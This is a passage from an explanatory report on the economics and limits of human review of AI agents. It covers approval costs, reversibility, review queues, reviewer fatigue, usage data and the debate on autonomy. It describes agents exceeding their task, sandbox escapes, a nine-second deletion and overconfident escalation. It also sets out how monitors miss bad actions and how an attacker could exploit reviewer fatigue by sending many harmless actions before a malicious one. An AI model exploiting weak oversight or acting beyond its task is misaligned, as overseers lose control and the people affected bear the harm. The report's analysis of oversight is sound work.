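The same method can trigger a demotion. The shop would compare a tolerable failure rate of 1% with a bad rate of 5%. Each failure among the checked refunds then multiplies the score by 5, and each clean refund multiplies it by about 0.96. If the score starts at 1, two failures with no more than five clean refunds between them bring it above 20, and the agent loses its exemption.

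A long clean record weakens this alarm. After 50 clean checks, the score has fallen to 0.13, and even three wrong refunds in a row would not raise it to 20. The shop can restart the score at 1 every month, but then each month carries up to a 5% chance of demoting an agent that is still within the limit.

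## Speed against safety

Collecting a clean record costs money too. If the engineer's time is worth $90 an hour and each approval takes 33 seconds, the median for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, an approval costs about 83 cents. The 299 error-free approvals needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would cost about $248. An agent that got 1% of its small refunds wrong would lose the shop at most $96 a year, so the approvals would cost more than two years of those mistakes. For an action that could lose the shop thousands of dollars, the same number of approvals could cost less than a single mistake.

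### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if

p · H · c > k + (1 − p) · f · A

Here p is the chance that the action does harm, H is the size of that harm and c is the share of harmful actions that the check catches. The cost of running the check, including the delay, is k, its false-positive rate is f and the cost of one false alarm is A.

If one in 500 of the shop's deploys would cause a $50,000 loss, a perfect check would be worth $100 per deploy. A check that catches 13.6% of bad deploys, the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment, would save $13.60, and one that catches 89%, the automated reviewer's rate, would save $89. Both savings are far more than the 83 cents for the engineer or the few cents that a model's review might cost. If each false alarm wastes $15 of somebody's time, auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% adds only six cents per deploy.

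The value of a second check depends on how much expected loss remains after the first. The automated reviewer leaves $11. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the reviewer had missed, and an engineer who did no better would save 57 cents, less than the 83 cents the check costs. If the engineer instead caught 76% of the remaining bad deploys, the rate at which Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught unsafe requests with the best prompt, the second check would save about $8.

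Waiting for a review can cost more than the review. While the payment fix waits for approval, the site keeps charging customers twice. If the fault costs the shop $50 an hour, leaving the fix in the engineer's inbox for an hour costs 60 times as much as the 33 seconds the engineer spends reading it.

The rule also assumes the shop can absorb the loss. If $50,000 would close the business, the owners should pay more than $100 to avoid a 1 in 500 chance of it, for the same reason people buy insurance. And p is always a guess, because nobody knows how often agents go beyond their task.

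### Reversibility and frequency

It is tempting to put checks where the agent makes the most mistakes. The cost rule points elsewhere, as these invented figures show:

| Action | Chance of a harmful mistake | Cost of one mistake | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on the agent's own branch | 1 in 20 | $5 | 25 cents |
| Refund under $20 | 1 in 100 | $20 | 20 cents |
| Deploy to the live site | 1 in 500 | $50,000 | $100 |
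| Change the live database, with no separate backup | 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | $200 |

Edits go wrong 500 times as often as database changes, but checking a database change is worth 800 times as much as checking an edit. An ordinary approval prompt costs 83 cents, which is more than it saves on either of the first two actions, even if the engineer catches every mistake.

Making an action reversible can reduce the expected loss more than checking it does. If the shop could undo a bad deploy within minutes, the loss might fall from $50,000 to $2,000. The expected loss per deploy would then fall from $100 to $4, a bigger saving than the automated reviewer provides. An approval prompt that catches 13.6% of bad deploys would then save only 54 cents per deploy and would no longer pay for itself. The engineer can also check reversible actions afterwards, while the agent keeps working.

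Many actions are reversible only for a while, because later work builds on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this into a formula for the average cost per action:

T(a) = r(1 − a) + h · a · (1 + βa)

In this model, a is the share of actions left unreviewed, r is the cost of one review, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The term βa represents errors that spread through other unreviewed work. Without it, the best policy is to review everything or nothing. With it, total cost is lowest when a = (r − h) / 2βh, if that value lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should have 22% of its actions reviewed. When expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the share reviewed rises to 92%.

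The formula treats all actions alike and assumes that a review catches every error. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, a review is worthwhile only if the expected harm is more than seven times the cost of the review, leaving aside errors that spread. The shop knows which actions are hard to undo, so it can do better than reviewing a fixed share of all actions.

Another approach is to let the agent decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best rule: ask if the chance of being right is below

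1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If a refund is $20 and a human review costs 83 cents, the agent should ask for review whenever it is less than about 96% sure, assuming the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the agent should ask only when it is less than about 69% sure.

The researchers told each of eight models how accurate its prediction was likely to be and recorded whether it acted or asked. The models followed no common rule. Some acted more often than not once they were about 55% likely to be right, while others mostly asked even above 90%. Models from the same family differed widely, and most were overconfident without the accuracy information. Telling a model the costs helped most when it also reasoned before deciding. Training one model to work through the calculation made it almost perfect, but its accuracy fell to about 84% without the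 accuracy information, which a real agent would rarely have. These were mostly small models, and current ones may judge better, but the shop still has good reason to set the rule in the harness.

### One reviewer and many agents

So far the engineer has had one agent. Suppose a review takes five minutes on average, and each agent asks for two an hour at random times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before a review starts:

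wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [(1 + v) / 2] · average review time

The share of the reviewer's time that is busy is ρ. The variability of review times is v, the variance divided by the square of the mean. With v = 1, the waits are:

| Agents | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1 minute |
| 3 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from three agents to five increases requests by 67% and makes the wait five times as long. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, waiting agents send no new requests, so the queue can't grow without limit. But more of the agents sit idle, and each additional agent adds less output.

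Because of the variability term, an agent can reduce the average work per task and still make tasks wait longer. Suppose an engineer gets a task every two hours on average and needs exactly one hour for each. The average wait is 30 minutes. With an agent, each task needs only a ten-minute review, but one in 20 comes back later and takes ten hours to repair. The engineer's average work per task falls from 60 minutes to 40, yet the average wait rises to almost two hours because other tasks queue behind the repairs. If the engineer was already close to overload, the agent shortens the wait instead. With a task every 62 minutes on average, the wait would fall from 15 hours to about seven.

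Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer who wants to keep the queue short should check less. Every minute spent on one output delays all the others, so the reviewer lets more medium-risk work through unread and spends less time on the rest. The result applies to an ideal reviewer, but it suggests that careless approval under pressure is partly a staffing problem.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, but accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by submitting 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. The attack succeeded about 40% of the time if the system sent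 most routine actions for review, but failed if it sent about a quarter of them. Turan notes that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers.

One remedy is to slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load. When requests exceed the cap, the system must delay them, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The shop would lose some speed when the queue fills, which is better than losing the check without noticing.

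### How users set the balance

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed account of how people balance speed and control. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

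This is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from the start. An agent that never stops for approval may also work longer in each turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than 5% per turn. Interrupting also doesn't protect against something as fast as PocketOS's nine-second deletion.

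Anthropic examined about a million tool calls that other companies' agents made through its public interface. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for simple work (87%).

These percentages are rough. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic's staff checked its work, they found it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic could see single calls but not whole sessions, and it could not always tell real work from tests. Agents that make more calls also count for more in the percentages. The 0.8% is only a share of calls. In the shop, it would be 80 of the month's 10,000 calls, which could include nearly all the serious risk.

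Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent public collection of real coding sessions, partly contradicts this. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts. The samples and definitions differ, but a company should not count on the agent to ask before its user notices a problem.

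Newer figures suggest people have given up more control over individual actions. In August, Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The automated reviewer then became the default, so the February figures come from a version that required far more approvals than the current one.

People have kept more control over the aim of the work than over how it is done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions, with chains of 12 actions in sessions with experts in the subject and five in sessions with novices. Claude made these classifications too, and the study left out sessions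 that ran without a user, a substantial share of the total.

### Output, review load and rework

In the August article, Anthropic also says that auto-mode users at companies ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier output. If it compared them with other users, the difference could easily come from who chose auto mode, because people who already produce a lot have the most prompts to click through and so the most reason to turn them off.

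There is good evidence that this kind of selection can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year. Early adopters of AI tools were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. A simple comparison of the two groups would have attributed that whole gap to the tools.

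He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to account for general trends. They estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Total output per developer doubled, but they could not determine how much of the remaining increase came from AI. Heavy users gained the most and light users gained nothing. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new projects, so most companies should expect smaller gains. They also measured the effect of the whole switch to AI tools, of which removing approval prompts is only a small part. Anthropic's change of default in August offers a better test of auto mode, because it affected many people who had not chosen that mode.

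The company's reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many changes went without human review as before. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

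The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because neither measure captures security flaws, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

Other data suggest similar pressure. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. It also cites a comparison by Faros AI, which sells analytics to software teams, of each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use periods, median time in review was more than five times as long, and merges without any review were 31% higher. Faros AI's customers may not be typical, and the high-use periods usually came later, when other things had also changed.

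Faster production may also create more repair work. In *SWE-chat*, code from sessions where people left the writing to the agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent wrote together and 0.12 when people wrote alone. People may leave different kinds of projects to an agent, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Rework can cancel out a gain in output. If a team ships 25% more changes but has to redo 28% of them instead of 10%, it ends up with no more usable changes than before.

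Randomized experiments would give stronger evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger experiment with newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how large.

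### How much human involvement to keep

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose the strongest limit on autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They assess how agents benefit or threaten values such as privacy, safety and accuracy at five levels of autonomy, from a model that only produces text to a fully autonomous agent. They find that most risks grow as people give up control. They argue that the central problem is that guardrails cover the actions their designers foresaw, while an agent that writes its own code can keep finding others. They see no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

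The sandbox escapes in 2026 support the paper's warning about unforeseen actions, but its definition is less helpful for deciding which agents count as fully autonomous. The paper's table describes the highest level as a model that creates and runs new code, which the shop's agent does whenever it runs tests. If the words "beyond predefined constraints" are decisive, the sandbox and the refund caps keep the agent semi-autonomous, and the dispute is about whether those limits hold. The paper's analysis is qualitative, so it can't show how much risk each step up in autonomy adds.

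In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for keeping people in charge of catastrophic decisions. It also shows that those people need independent information, which an engineer who sees only the command doesn't have.

A more moderate position is to keep people involved at consequential steps and automate the rest. In *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026) argues that companies should decide in advance where a person must take part, not just be notified. Bolling is most concerned with decisions about relationships, such as which customer needs a phone call, where harm may never show up in a log. Bolling runs an investor-relations technology company, and the piece is an opinion without data. Many developers surveyed by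 Wu and colleagues wanted something similar. When asked what would lead them to give agents more autonomy, 66% mentioned reliable work, and 59% asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) presents critics' argument that human approval cannot keep up at companies that will soon run agents by the thousands. A thousand agents like the shop's would make ten million calls a month, and reviewing each for 33 seconds would take more than 570 full-time people. Reviewing only the 0.8% that seem irreversible would take about five. At that scale, people can't approve every action, but they can approve the few that can't be undone, if software can reliably identify them.

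Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the low catch rates for approval prompts support its point. Its alternative needs the same scrutiny, since being able to intervene is of little use to someone who isn't watching or can't react in time.

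Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of the criticism but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that supervising agents wears down the skills that supervision requires, because people stop doing the work themselves and lose track of what the agent is doing. This could also affect future models, because training may reward plans that are easy to skim if developers treat approvals as a sign of success. They propose redesigning the job with fewer decisions, reviews in batches, enforced breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without AI. They also want people to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and they don't want anyone who benefits from an approval to give it. In the shop, the engineer could estimate a refund before seeing the agent's figure, and occasionally fix a payment fault by hand.

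They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is under way. They also think better explanations won't be enough, because tired people don't read them closely and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. Some of their evidence is indirect, such as a study of brain activity during essay writing, and they present their programme as something for others to test. Several of their measures would slow the work, and tracking how carefully people review is, as they acknowledge, a form of workplace surveillance.

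How much human review is worth paying for depends on how well people judge the few decisions left after an automated review. In the shop, the remaining expected loss is $11 per deploy, so an 83-cent human review pays for itself if it catches at least 7.5% of the bad deploys that the automated reviewer missed. The testers' 5% falls just short. If a bad deploy could cost $5 million instead of $50,000, catching 0.075% would be enough, so even a poor human check can be worth the delay when the possible loss is that large.
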